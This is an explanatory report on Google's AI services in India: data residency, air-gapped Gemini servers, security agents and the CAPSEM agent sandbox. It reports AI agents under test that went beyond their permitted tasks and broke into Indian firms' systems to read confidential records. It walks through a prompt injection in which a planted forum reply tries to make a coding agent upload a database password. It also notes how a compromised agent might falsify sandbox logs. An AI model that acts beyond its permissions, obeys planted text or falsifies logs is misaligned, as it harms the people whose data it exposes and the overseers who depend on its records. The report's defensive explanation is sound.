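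The Reserve Bank of India's circular is stricter about Mrs Iyer's two payments, because it requires companies that run payment systems to store the full details of domestic transactions only in India. The bank's later guidance lets them process a payment abroad if they delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier. Staff abroad can still look up the record in India for follow-up work such as refunds. The Reserve Bank had card networks in mind, and it is unclear how this guidance applies to a language model that reads a payment record months later. Many banks would rather pay for local processing than dispute this with their regulator.

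Stockbrokers and mutual funds have less choice, because the Securities and Exchange Board of India requires them to store and process data in India when they use cloud services. In December 2024, the regulator suspended a broader localisation clause in that year's cybersecurity framework, pending more consultation.

Government offices worry about confidentiality. In January 2025 the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek on office devices. Such offices are natural customers for a disconnected system, even where no law requires one.

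Running Gemini in an Indian data centre lets a bank use advanced AI while meeting rules on data location. Google claims this removes the trade-off between advanced AI and compliance, but the bank still needs a lawful reason to use a customer's data, and it remains responsible if the model drafts a letter denying her a refund she is owed.

### Newer models without the commitment

Google has made a similar promise for several generations of its cheaper, faster Flash models. Mishra reported in Business Standard that Indian organisations could store and process data locally with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed in July 2025. Das reported in *Google rolls out Gemini-3, with assurance it will localize India data* that Saurabh Tiwary, who runs Google's cloud AI business, went further that November, promising to launch "the most powerful Gemini models in India with full data residency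 support".

A year later Google had not kept this promise in the Gemini Enterprise app, its AI assistant for companies. In late November 2026, Google Cloud's *Data residency for Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus Editions* still listed Gemini 3.5 Flash as storing and processing data in India. Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash and all four Gemini 4 models were available only through the global service. Gemini 3.8 Flash could process data locally in Canada, Japan, Singapore and Britain, but not in India.

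A few months earlier, in August, Google Cloud offered local processing of Gemini 3.5 Flash in India but not in Canada. Google doesn't explain why India lost that lead. It may have too few suitable chips in its Indian data centres, or too few Indian customers for the newer models.

An administrator in India can still switch on a Gemini 4 model. The software shows a warning and, if the administrator accepts it, sends requests for that model to the global endpoint. A bank should therefore set a policy that blocks global processing, so that a single administrator can't send customers' transactions abroad.

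The Indian service lacks other features too. Video generation and answers based on Google Search are available only globally, and Google makes no commitment to store or process data from the app's coding tools in India. Companies have to ask their Google account team for access to the Indian region. Google Cloud's documentation is inconsistent about whether Indian customers can control their own encryption keys. Google marks the feature as supported in the entry for India, but in a note beside it tells customers to choose the United States or the European Union.

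### Inside the disconnected version

To install the air-gapped version, Google first surveys the site to check that the building has enough space, power and cooling. It then designs the system, and a hardware company delivers racks with the equipment already fitted, as Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains. The racks can include databases, monitoring tools and separate tamper-resistant devices that hold encryption keys, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*. Sambi (2026) reports in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that Google has added Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the range.

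Running Gemini on the connected version requires one Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, two 64-core processors and two terabytes of main memory, according to Google. The customer buys the server, and a Google technician visits to install the software.

Putting Gemini on someone else's premises is risky for Google because the model's weights are a trade secret, and anyone who copied them could run it without paying Google. Google lets others copy the weights of MedGemma, which AIIMS can download and change. For Gemini, it uses confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts part of its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

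In the usual setup, as NVIDIA describes it, the model's weights arrive encrypted. When the server starts, its chips produce a signed report on the hardware and the software running on it, a step called attestation. A separate service compares the report with what it should contain and releases the decryption key only if they match. The server then decrypts the weights inside the protected memory, where the model answers questions. If an engineer at the bank had altered the software to copy the weights, the report would not match and the service would not release the key.

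The connected version needs its constant internet link for attestation. An air-gapped machine can't contact Google, so attestation has to happen on the premises. Google Cloud's overview doesn't explain how.

VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reports that a system from Cirrascale, an American cloud company, can run Gemini fully disconnected from the internet. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said the model's weights exist only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Tampering with the protection shuts down the server, which then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. The hardware, a Dell server with eight GPUs, closely resembles that of Google's connected version, so an Indian buyer should ask for the connection requirements in writing.

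In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on confidential computing. It used less than $1,000 of equipment on a server's memory to extract secrets from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. The researchers then used stolen keys to fake the checks on Nvidia's GPUs. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it mainly threatens Google, whose secret is in the customer's building. The security of the bank's data depends more on the lack of an internet connection and on who can enter the server room.

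### Updates on a hard drive

To update an air-gapped system, staff download the new software on a computer with internet access, copy it to a portable drive and carry it inside. Before installing it, they calculate a checksum, a short code based on the whole file, and compare it with the one Google published. If even one character of the file has changed, the two codes will almost certainly differ.

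Updates come as numbered releases, which can have faults. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.2 release notes* (2026), from two weeks after the Bengaluru event, list fixes for new virtual machines that wouldn't start and for a network setting that blocked remote access. The release also had known problems, including errors during upgrades and monitoring screens that showed no data. In the public cloud, Google's engineers would deal with most of this. In an air-gapped system, the customer or its contractor has to plan the upgrade, and the system stays exposed to any known security hole until the upgrade is finished.

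A new version of Gemini requires new weights. Driggers said that Cirrascale's customers can get them by connecting briefly to Google over a private line, and that those who can never connect get a replacement server with the new model while Cirrascale wipes the old server.

Disconnected customers also lose Gemini's web search and can't rent extra chips on busy days. The standard speech recogniser in the air-gapped racks covers 13 languages in total, which is fewer than the number of main languages in India.

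It is also unclear which Gemini model an Indian customer would get. Google made Gemini generally available for air-gapped sites in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025), and a post by Google names Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro. But in June 2026, Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models* listed only text-embedding models for the air-gapped version. For the connected version, the technical guide names only Gemini 2.5 Flash. In July, Indian companies could already rent a Flash model three generations newer, if 3.1 and 3.5 count as separate generations.

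### Prices and customers

The public service charges by the token. Opper's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, a reseller's price list, gives $1.50 per million tokens of input and $9 per million of output, with 10% more for processing in the European Union or Britain. It has no Indian price. If Mrs Iyer's case took 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, the ordinary price would be:

(3,000 × $1.50 + 500 × $9) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.009

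A million such cases would cost $9,000. A server with eight H200 GPUs costs several hundred thousand dollars before the software licence, electricity and staff, so a bank would need a great many queries, or a strong legal reason, to justify buying one.

Google quotes prices for the air-gapped version only on request. The connected infrastructure starts at $35 a month per virtual processor with a minimum of 96, or $3,360 a month for a site, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*. A five-year commitment lowers that to $1,344 a month. These prices cover the basic infrastructure on the customer's own hardware, and Google lists no price for adding Gemini.

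Google's July announcement named no Indian customer for either option, and none seems to have come forward by early December. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* identifies three Singaporean government agencies, the Japanese telephone company KDDI and the cloud company Liquid C2 as early users. Google lists Airtel as a partner for Distributed Cloud, but that doesn't show that an Indian bank or ministry is using Gemini on it.

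### Is it sovereignty?

American courts can order Google to hand over data even if it is processed in Mumbai. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid order must hand over data in its possession or control, wherever the data is stored. In principle, that includes Mrs Iyer's transactions on Google's machines. Google's policy is to refer governments to the customer where possible and to challenge requests it considers too broad. This probably stops many requests, but Google can't promise to disobey a lawful order. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent.

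The air-gapped version answers this objection much better, because Google has no copy of the data to hand over and no connection through which to fetch one.

Neither arrangement gives India control over the model. Google decides which versions to offer, how long to support them and what to charge. A Canadian developer describes this kind of dependence in a forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*. The developer's family wellness app has to process its data in Canada, but Google was winding down support for the model the app used, and the recommended replacements seemed to be available only in the United States, the European Union or the global service. An Indian company that built its systems around Gemini 3.5 Flash could face the same problem when Google retires that model.

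A foreign government can also cut off a service. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. An air-gapped system would probably keep running through such a dispute, but it would gradually become less useful and less safe without new models, security updates or spare parts.

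Google's best reply is that customers can leave. It builds Distributed Cloud on widely used open-source software, and the same racks can run open-weight models such as Gemma. A bank that keeps its own test cases and writes software that works with several models could replace Gemini in weeks or months. This limits Google's power over prices, though moving is harder if the bank has also adopted Google's tools for building agents. "Data residency" accurately describes the Gemini 3.5 Flash commitment, but "sovereignty" overstates it. The air-gapped version offers sovereignty only in the sense of control over data.

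### Rivals and Indian models

Other American companies make similar offers. OpenAI began letting business customers store data in India in May 2025, and in February 2026 it agreed to become the first customer of Tata's new data-centre business, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity. Microsoft said that by the end of 2025 it would process Indian customers' Copilot requests within the country. Google's Gemini Enterprise app includes Anthropic's models, but without storage or processing in India.

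Google had a lead in disconnected systems. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported that in 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic let customers run its latest proprietary models on their own premises. The lead has since narrowed. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a comparable arrangement for SpaceXAI models on Dell servers.

An organisation that cares most about control could use an open-weight model instead. Sarvam, the Bengaluru company that also makes speech recognisers, has released a language model with 105 billion weights, which it trained on computers subsidised by the government's IndiaAI Mission. Anyone can keep a copy, which neither Sarvam nor a foreign court can withdraw. The model is weaker than the best American ones, but finding two identical payments and drafting a polite letter don't require the best model. Sarvam still relies on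 American technology, since it trained the model on Nvidia chips.

In 2024, the Indian government approved ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. Google plans to spend about 12 times as much on a single project.

### The Visakhapatnam data centres

That project is a $15 billion AI hub in and around Visakhapatnam, a port on India's east coast, with the Adani Group's data-centre venture and Airtel as partners. Google announced it in October 2025 and plans to spend the money between 2026 and 2030. According to *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026), the hub will have three campuses and should help spread AI services and Indian-language tools. The July commitment doesn't depend on the hub, since Google's existing centres already run Gemini 3.5 Flash.

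The hub's planned capacity is one gigawatt. Running at full power all year, it would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, about as much as 6 million people use at India's average rate. Google says the hub will run on clean energy. Solar panels in India produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so powering the hub with solar alone would take around four gigawatts of panels, plus batteries for the night.

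Google plans to use air cooling in Visakhapatnam, whereas many data centres cool their chips by evaporating water. Alexander Smith, who works on Google's infrastructure and energy in the region, told Business Standard that the hub would use about as much water as a corporate office of similar size, according to *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ* (Deshmukh, 2026). His comparison is plausible because air cooling usually uses less water but more electricity. A figure in litres per day would be easier for residents to check.

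Many residents are not convinced. In October, The New Indian Express' *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026) described one campaign poster that shows handcuffs around Google's logo and another that warns people "cannot drink data". Excavators were by then clearing forest and farmland. The public cost is also in dispute. Priyank Kharge, the IT minister of the rival state of Karnataka, put Andhra Pradesh's incentives for Google at ₹22,000 crore, or roughly $2.5 billion.

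Google broke ground in April 2026. By late September the state had registered 425 acres in the names of two companies, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026). Smith said in August that the first phase would take another 24 to 30 months, so it would finish between August 2028 and February 2029. The state's chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, plans to open the centre at the start of that range, on Independence Day, 15 August 2028, according to *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028* (Aruna, 2026).

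*Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 Google and the state government added plans for local hardware assembly, clean energy, education and health care. One facility would assemble AI chips, cooling systems and networking equipment, supported by a 91-acre logistics site. Both are still plans, according to *Google's Andhra Pradesh plan adds an AI equipment facility and logistics campus* (NYOOOZ, 2026). Google has not said which Gemini models the hub will run for Indian customers, or whether it will reserve any capacity for them. New undersea cables will connect Visakhapatnam to Singapore, Australia, the Middle East and Europe, so the hub's chips could just as easily serve customers abroad.

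## Sec-Gemini and AI for cyber defence

In July 2026 Google said it was bringing Sec-Gemini v3, an AI agent for cybersecurity, to trusted testers in government and business. It named only one, the Indian online retailer Flipkart. Google built Sec-Gemini to help security teams work out what happened in an attack. The company also makes AI tools that find and repair software weaknesses before attackers exploit them, and it released several of these in the months after the Bengaluru event.

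### What a security team does with an alert

A security operations team watches an organisation's computers for signs of a break-in. Suppose someone logs in to an online shop at 2.14 a.m. with a warehouse manager's password and downloads 40,000 customer addresses. Monitoring software raises an alert, because the manager normally works in the daytime and looks up one address at a time.

An analyst first has to decide whether the alert is real, a step called triage. The manager may be working late before a festival sale and need the full list. The analyst checks where the login came from, which program downloaded the addresses and what started that program. If the analyst finds no innocent explanation, they lock the account and take the manager's laptop off the network.

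Analysts may have to investigate hundreds of alerts a day, according to Google Cloud. At ten minutes each, 200 alerts would take about 33 hours, so a small team would have to skip or rush some of them.

A real attack gives the security team two more tasks. One is digital forensics, which means reconstructing the attack from logs, the records computers keep of logins, programs and files. The team might find that the attacker stole the password from an infected laptop three weeks earlier and also got into the payroll system. The other is malware analysis, which means working out what a harmful program does by reading its code or running it on an isolated computer. The team then knows what to look for on the company's other laptops.

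Google says Sec-Gemini v3 can help automate incident investigation, forensics and malware analysis, but its announcement doesn't explain how. A separate Google product gives some idea of how incident investigation could be automated. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that explains in plain language the commands someone ran, reconstructs which program started which, and then judges whether the alert was real, giving its reasons. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most.

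If the agent wrongly dismisses a real attack, perhaps nobody will look at it again. If it mistakes the festival sale preparations for a theft and locks the warehouse accounts, orders stop. Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* therefore recommends that analysts keep control of high-impact actions. Attackers can also try to mislead the agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text it will read, such as a file name. Prompt injection is among the dangers that CAPSEM, Google's virtual machine for agents, is supposed to contain.

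### Version 1 and its test scores

A language model's weights contain nothing about software flaws discovered after its training ended. Sec-Gemini v1, from April 2025, dealt with this by connecting Gemini to data that Google keeps up to date. This included OSV, Google's database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, and its intelligence on hacking groups. In *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model*, Burzstein and Tishchenko (2025) give the example of a question about Salt Typhoon. Sec-Gemini recognised Salt Typhoon as a hacking group, which some other models did not, and could explain the vulnerabilities connected with it. Google offered v1 free to selected organisations for research.

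Google reported that v1 beat other models by at least 11% on the CTI-MCQ test and at least 10.5% on CTI-RCM. Both tests come from *CTIBench*, a collection by Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024). CTI-MCQ has 2,500 multiple-choice questions on topics such as attack techniques, countermeasures and security standards. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write most of the questions from reference works, then removed or corrected faulty ones.

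In CTI-RCM, a model must identify the type of programming mistake behind a vulnerability from its description, choosing from a catalogue of more than 900. Alam and colleagues illustrate the task with a flaw in a media-sharing app. The description includes a distracting list of things an attacker could do, but the answer depends on one phrase that identifies the mistake. The best model they tested in 2024, ChatGPT-4, got 71% right on CTI-MCQ and 72% on CTI-RCM.

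Burzstein and Tishchenko attribute v1's lead to its connected data. This is a real advantage, since human analysts look things up too, but it makes the CTI-RCM score harder to interpret. The test's correct answers come from a public vulnerability database, so v1 might have found some of them in its connected data, while its rivals had to work them out from the description. Burzstein and Tishchenko don't mention any step to prevent this.

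Neither test requires a model to investigate an alert, but some newer tests are closer to analysts' work. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) follows the steps analysts take to research a threat. Models have to pick out the relevant items from 488 articles, search for more detail and write a report. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that no model met professional standards, even though an earlier study had found GPT-4o better than human experts on structured questions. The test came out four months before Google announced v3, so the results don't establish how good v3 is, but they show why a high score on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that a tool can investigate real attacks well.

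### Timesketch and version 3

By summer 2025 Google had turned Sec-Gemini into an agent for forensics. In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025) announced that it would work in Timesketch, Google's open-source program for analysing attacks, and carry out the initial investigation of an incident. Timesketch puts events from many sources on a shared timeline. For the online shop, it could show the laptop's infection, the login at 2.14 and the download in order, using records from three different systems.

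Kantchelian, van Dantzig and Kramer (2025) explain in *Autonomous Timeline Analysis and Threat Hunting* that an investigator may have to search hundreds of millions of log records of hundreds of types, which can take weeks. Their agent looks for suspicious records without a list of known attack patterns. They tested it on 100 computer systems compromised in real attacks, and reported high recall (the share of relevant records it found) and high precision (the share of flagged records that were relevant). The summary of their talk gives no figures for either.

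High precision is difficult to achieve because, as in screening for leprosy, the cases being sought are rare. Suppose 500 out of 100 million records belong to an attack. An agent that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the others will flag 450 relevant records and about 1,000 irrelevant ones. Only 31% of the flagged records would be relevant, though reading 1,450 records is still far less work than reading 100 million. The test also couldn't show how often the agent would report an attack on a system where there hadn't been one, because attackers had broken into all 100 systems.

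Google published no scores for v3 with its July announcement. Neither Google nor Flipkart seems to have reported results from the Indian trial by early December 2026. Flipkart could produce results with fairly little effort by testing v3 on a mix of false alarms and old incidents that its analysts have already solved, and counting the model's mistakes on each.

### CodeMender and the newer models

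Sec-Gemini investigates attacks, and another Google agent, CodeMender, repairs code to prevent them. If the online shop's website showed customers orders without checking that they had placed them, CodeMender could detect the flaw, add the missing check and test the new code. CodeMender follows Big Sleep, a Google agent that finds unknown vulnerabilities but doesn't repair them. Walker reported that in 2025 Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about, and that Google was able to stop them from exploiting it.

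| Tool | Announced | Main security use | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sec-Gemini v3 in India | 14 July 2026 | Investigating attacks | Selected testers, including Flipkart |
| CodeMender with ordinary Gemini models | 21 July 2026 | Finding and repairing flaws | Google Cloud customers |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 21 July 2026 | The same, inside CodeMender | Governments and trusted partners |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | 2 September 2026 | The same, inside CodeMender | Fairwind members |
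| Gemini 4 Argon | By 1 October 2026 | General model that can also find flaws | Fairwind members |

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber a week after the Bengaluru event. It is a fine-tuned version of Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model Google had just promised to run inside India. Google intended it as a cheap model to be run many times in place of an expensive one run once, because a large program has too many possible paths for one pass to cover. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes a trial on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. With the same number of attempts each, the new model found 55 different confirmed problems, the ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36.

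Conditions were less equal in Google's comparison on CyberGym, a public test. CodeMender could call the Google model up to five times for each answer, while the rivals' scores came from their own makers. *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the model's successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, scored 86.2% on CyberGym but only 47.2% on CWE-Bench, which tests repairs. The two tests contain different problems, so the gap doesn't prove that repair is harder. But because the model scored below 50% on repairs, a company should have a programmer review each one. A bad repair could stop customers from paying, or hide the flaw without removing it.

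### Vetted defenders and everyone else

Google restricts its strongest security models because a model that finds flaws for companies to fix can also find them for attackers. Popa and Flynn acknowledge that 3.5 Flash Cyber produced a working attack on one of Google's own services in an internal test. Giving defenders early access lets them repair their systems before attackers get similar tools.

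Google provides this early access through the Fairwind Program, which it started on 2 September. Flynn (2026) reports more than 650 partners worldwide in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* but doesn't say how many are Indian. Google prioritises governments, operators of essential services such as hospitals and power networks, and companies that make widely used software. Members must limit access to their own security staff and protect accounts with more than a password.

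*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon also went first to vetted defenders, without the usual guardrails. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use around the world. By late November, Google's business customers could choose any of the four Gemini 4 models, so the vetted group's head start lasted less than two months, though its access without guardrails may be a longer-lasting advantage.

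One objection is that this leaves out smaller Indian organisations, which attackers also target. In April 2026, CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, warned that the risks from advanced AI extended to small businesses and individuals, as CyberPeace's *India Raises the Alarm* explains. A chain of twelve pharmacies in Nagpur, for example, holds thousands of people's prescriptions but doesn't fit easily into any of Google's priority groups. If one technician looks after all its computers, it also lacks the internal security team that Fairwind's rules assume.

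Google argues that small organisations benefit indirectly. The pharmacies probably buy their billing software, so if its maker uses Fairwind to repair a flaw, every shop that installs the update is safer. Any Google Cloud customer can also use CodeMender with the ordinary Gemini models. Google's argument is reasonable for common software from a careful supplier, but these tools don't help much with a billing program that a local developer wrote in 2014 and nobody maintains.

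Even free access to Sec-Gemini would do little for the pharmacies unless they kept useful logs and had someone to act on its findings. They would get more from hands-on help. Flynn says Google.org has put $36 million into 35 "cyber clinics" that have supported more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and local utilities, but the clinics are all in the United States. An Indian engineering college could run a similar clinic and use CodeMender on behalf of local businesses, with students checking each repair.

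### AI agents inside Indian companies' systems

On 15 October 2026, CERT-In disclosed that AI agents had broken into the live systems of Indian organisations and read confidential records. AI companies had been testing the agents, which went beyond their permitted tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026). CERT-In did not name the AI companies or the victims.

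In *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Goswamy (2026) calls the incident the first India has disclosed in which an AI agent, rather than a person, carried out the attack. Goswamy sees the response as an early test of whether India and the United States can manage the risks of advanced AI together. CERT-In didn't say where the AI companies were based, but OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, have disclosed similar incidents elsewhere. If an American company's agent enters an Indian company's system, the American company has the best record of what the agent did, and India needs its cooperation to get that record.

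None of the victims noticed the intrusions. They came to light only when the AI companies reviewed their tests and reported them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026). Criminals will not report their own intrusions. Undetected intrusions are also a problem for any defensive tool that waits for an alert, since without one it has nothing to investigate. The Timesketch agent, which can search logs for signs of an unknown attack, would be more useful here if the organisation had kept its logs.

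CERT-In also found criminals using freely available AI tools to attack Indian systems for money. Attacks that used to take days took a few hours, and attackers returned within days to victims who had not fully cleaned up. A security team that waits until Monday morning to read its alerts will therefore be too late for an attack that began on Saturday night. The team also needs good forensics after an attack, because changing a stolen password won't help if the laptop that leaked it is still infected.

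### Research with IIT Delhi and IIT Madras

Accounts differ on what Google is researching with two engineering institutes. Google lists scam detection at IIT Delhi and firmware cryptography at IIT Madras, while Entrepreneur India lists agent safety, including early threat detection and "Guardian Agents".

"Early threat detection" could be a loose description of the IIT Delhi project. Fraudsters usually have to prepare before they contact anyone. They might put up a copy of an electricity company's payment page on Monday, open bank accounts to receive the money on Tuesday and send the first text messages on Thursday. If software spotted the page on Monday, browsers could warn people before anyone paid. But the software would also have to avoid blocking the company's own new website.

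Nothing in the magazine's account corresponds to the firmware project. Firmware starts before a device's operating system, so ordinary antivirus software may not detect that someone has altered it. To guard against this, a manufacturer can sign its firmware with a secret key, and the device checks the signature each time it starts. If even a small part of the code has changed, the check fails and the device can refuse to run it. The protection fails if someone steals the key, or if the device still accepts an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw.

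The term "guardian agents" usually means AI systems that watch other agents and block risky actions, such as a shopping agent's attempt to send a customer's whole address book to a seller. Neither account gives a budget, timetable or researchers' names.

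## CAPSEM, a virtual machine for each AI agent

CAPSEM is a free program that runs an AI agent inside its own virtual machine, so if the agent goes wrong, it can damage only what is inside that machine. Google's Privacy and Security Research team developed it, and in July 2026 Google offered it to Indian startups that build agents. The name is short for Capabilities Security for Agents, and the project's documentation spells it Capsem. Its main users are programmers, since the virtual machine comes with three coding agents installed: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex.

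### How a web page can give an agent orders

Suppose Farhan writes software for a company in Pune that delivers home-cooked lunches. The app has stopped sending text messages to customers, and he asks a coding agent on his laptop to find out why. The agent reads and runs his code, searches the web for the error message and opens a forum page about it. Somebody has written one of the replies for AI agents instead of people. It says the fix requires uploading the project's settings file, which contains the password to the company's customer database, to a certain address.

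This is a prompt injection. The language model receives Farhan's request, his code and the forum page as one sequence of tokens. Training can make a model favour its owner's instructions over text it comes across, but does not guarantee that it will treat the page only as information. If the model mistakes the reply for a step in the repair, the software around it carries out the upload. The agent may still fix the text messages, so Farhan has no reason to suspect anything.

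The damage depends on what the agent can access. An agent running under Farhan's account can normally access everything he can, including his other projects, his saved passwords and the keys to the company's servers. He could make it ask permission before every command, but a repair might take 80 commands, and by the fiftieth he would probably be approving them without reading them.

CAPSEM's designers assumed that an agent will sometimes obey the wrong person. CAPSEM's *Security Model* classes everything inside the virtual machine, including its operating system, as untrusted, and the system relies on software outside the machine to contain it.

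### Why a container isn't enough

Programmers commonly use containers to separate programs. A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a restricted view of the computer. But all the containers on a computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A flaw in the kernel could therefore let a program in one container reach everything else on the computer.

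A virtual machine has its own kernel. If Farhan's agent took complete control of that kernel, it would control only a simulated computer with one project on it. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, would still separate the agent from the laptop's real kernel.

Capsem's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends containers for packaging software, even inside a CAPSEM machine, but rejects them as the outer boundary. That seems right for an agent that reads web pages written by strangers. Hypervisors have flaws too, but a hypervisor usually exposes far fewer functions to the guest (the system inside the virtual machine) than a full kernel exposes to a container, so there is less to attack. Every agent needs a whole operating system, which uses some memory and adds a short wait.

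### A small computer with one folder

On a Mac, CAPSEM uses Apple's virtualisation software, and on Linux it uses KVM, which is part of the Linux kernel. Both rely on processor features that keep the guest out of the host's memory.

The virtual machine runs an unusually bare version of Linux. According to Capsem's *Kernel Hardening*, a typical Linux kernel has about 8,000 options switched on. CAPSEM's developers started with everything off and switched on about 200, which gives a kernel of about 5 megabytes. It has no support for USB, sound or Bluetooth, and even a user with full administrator rights cannot load extra code into it while it runs. The main system files are read-only. Automatic tests check these properties inside the running machine.

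Farhan's agent works in a folder that the virtual machine shares with his laptop. Each time the agent tries to open a file, CAPSEM checks the file's actual location and refuses to open it if it is outside the folder. The agent therefore can't reach Farhan's tax returns by creating a link to them in the project. Capsem's *Virtualization Security* also lists limits on the agent's use of the laptop, such as a maximum of 4,096 open files, so that a runaway program can't bring down the whole computer.

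The agent can still ruin the project because it needs permission to change the code. CAPSEM therefore copies the folder every five minutes and keeps the last 12 copies, according to Capsem's *Hypervisor Architecture*. If the agent deletes the wrong files, Farhan can restore a copy from up to an hour earlier. He still needs ordinary backups because he may discover an error too late to undo it this way.

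### One web request, step by step

The virtual machine has no real network card. Capsem's *Network Isolation* calls it "air-gapped", but unlike Google's air-gapped Gemini servers, CAPSEM's guest can reach the internet, though only through a proxy, a program on the laptop that passes requests on. When Farhan's agent opens the forum page, the request goes through five steps:

1. The agent's software looks up the forum's numerical internet address. The lookup travels over a private channel to the laptop, where CAPSEM checks the forum's name against its rules and records the lookup.
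2. The agent's software tries to open an encrypted connection. The guest redirects it to a small relay, which passes it over another private channel to the proxy.
3. The proxy presents a certificate in the forum's name. The guest accepts it, so the proxy can decrypt the request and read which page the agent wants and what data it is sending.
4. CAPSEM compares the request with its rules. It can allow the request, block it, hold it until a person decides, or change it, for example by removing a password.
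5. If the rules allow the request, the proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real forum, passes the page back to the agent and records what happened.

The upload demanded in the forum reply would take the same route. Farhan has no rule that allows the attacker's address, so CAPSEM would refuse the request and return an error. Other kinds of connection, including those to unencrypted web pages, fail altogether, which also blocks some legitimate work. Programs usually connect to databases in a different way from how they load web pages, so Farhan's agent couldn't reach the customer database directly even if he wanted it to.

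Step 3 would be an attack if a stranger did it. Oddly, the secret key behind the certificates is also public, so anyone can make certificates that the guest will accept. Capsem's *MITM Proxy* defends this on the grounds that only CAPSEM's own virtual machines trust the key, and that publishing it lets people check that there is no hidden interception. Farhan's ordinary browser doesn't trust the key, so nobody can use it to spy on his banking there.

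The rules can refer to a site, a path within it, the type of request, or words in the data. For example, a company could let its agents read from a code-sharing site but stop them from posting anything under one client's name. It can also lock the settings on its programmers' laptops by distributing a file that users can't override. However, Capsem evaluates every request on the laptop itself. Capsem's *Telemetry And Remote Enforcement*, from June 2026, describes a central server that would evaluate requests for the whole company as not yet available.

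### What the log contains

CAPSEM keeps a separate log for each virtual machine. According to Capsem's *Session Telemetry*, the log includes web requests, commands, changed files and calls to AI models with their estimated cost. The log is outside the shared folder, so the agent can't open or edit it. Web request entries are especially trustworthy because the proxy writes them on the laptop. Some command records come from the guest's kernel, so an agent that had taken over that kernel might be able to falsify them.

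For each web request, the log keeps up to the first 4 kilobytes of data in each direction. That would help Farhan see what the agent tried to send. But after a blocked upload, the log may contain the database password, so he should guard the log as carefully as the settings file.

The user also has to decide in advance whether to keep the log, because deleting a temporary virtual machine deletes its log too. A company that wants evidence for a later investigation should use a permanent virtual machine or copy the log elsewhere before deleting a temporary one.

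### Can the agent see the keys?

Google said in July that CAPSEM keeps "raw credentials entirely outside" the agent's reach, but the project's documentation from a month earlier doesn't support this. According to Capsem's *Getting Started*, users should put their API keys, the long passwords that give a program access to a paid service, in a settings file on the laptop. CAPSEM forwards the keys into the virtual machine when it starts.

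The same guide says that the keys are never written to the guest's files. That gives little protection, because an agent can read a key without a file. Capsem's *Settings System*, from March 2026, explains that CAPSEM passes keys in as environment variables, named values that programs in the session can normally read. It also describes a file inside the virtual machine that holds passwords for the code-sharing system Git. CAPSEM also supplied the keys for AI services that the user had switched off, so that the user could switch them on later without a restart.

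Google may have changed the design just before the Bengaluru event, but no later documentation seems to describe one. Under the June design, the network rules would be the main thing stopping a key from leaving the machine.

Docker, which makes the best-known container software, describes a better design, a sandbox (a closed-off space for running untrusted programs) in which the agent has only a placeholder for the key. The real key stays on the host, and a proxy inserts it when a request goes out to the right service. An agent that obeyed a planted instruction could give away only the placeholder, which a thief couldn't use elsewhere. The agent could still use the real key through the proxy, perhaps to run up a large bill. CAPSEM's developers could probably add this design, since its proxy already reads and alters requests.

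Whatever the design, Farhan can reduce the risk by giving the agent a key with a low spending limit and a test database of invented customers.

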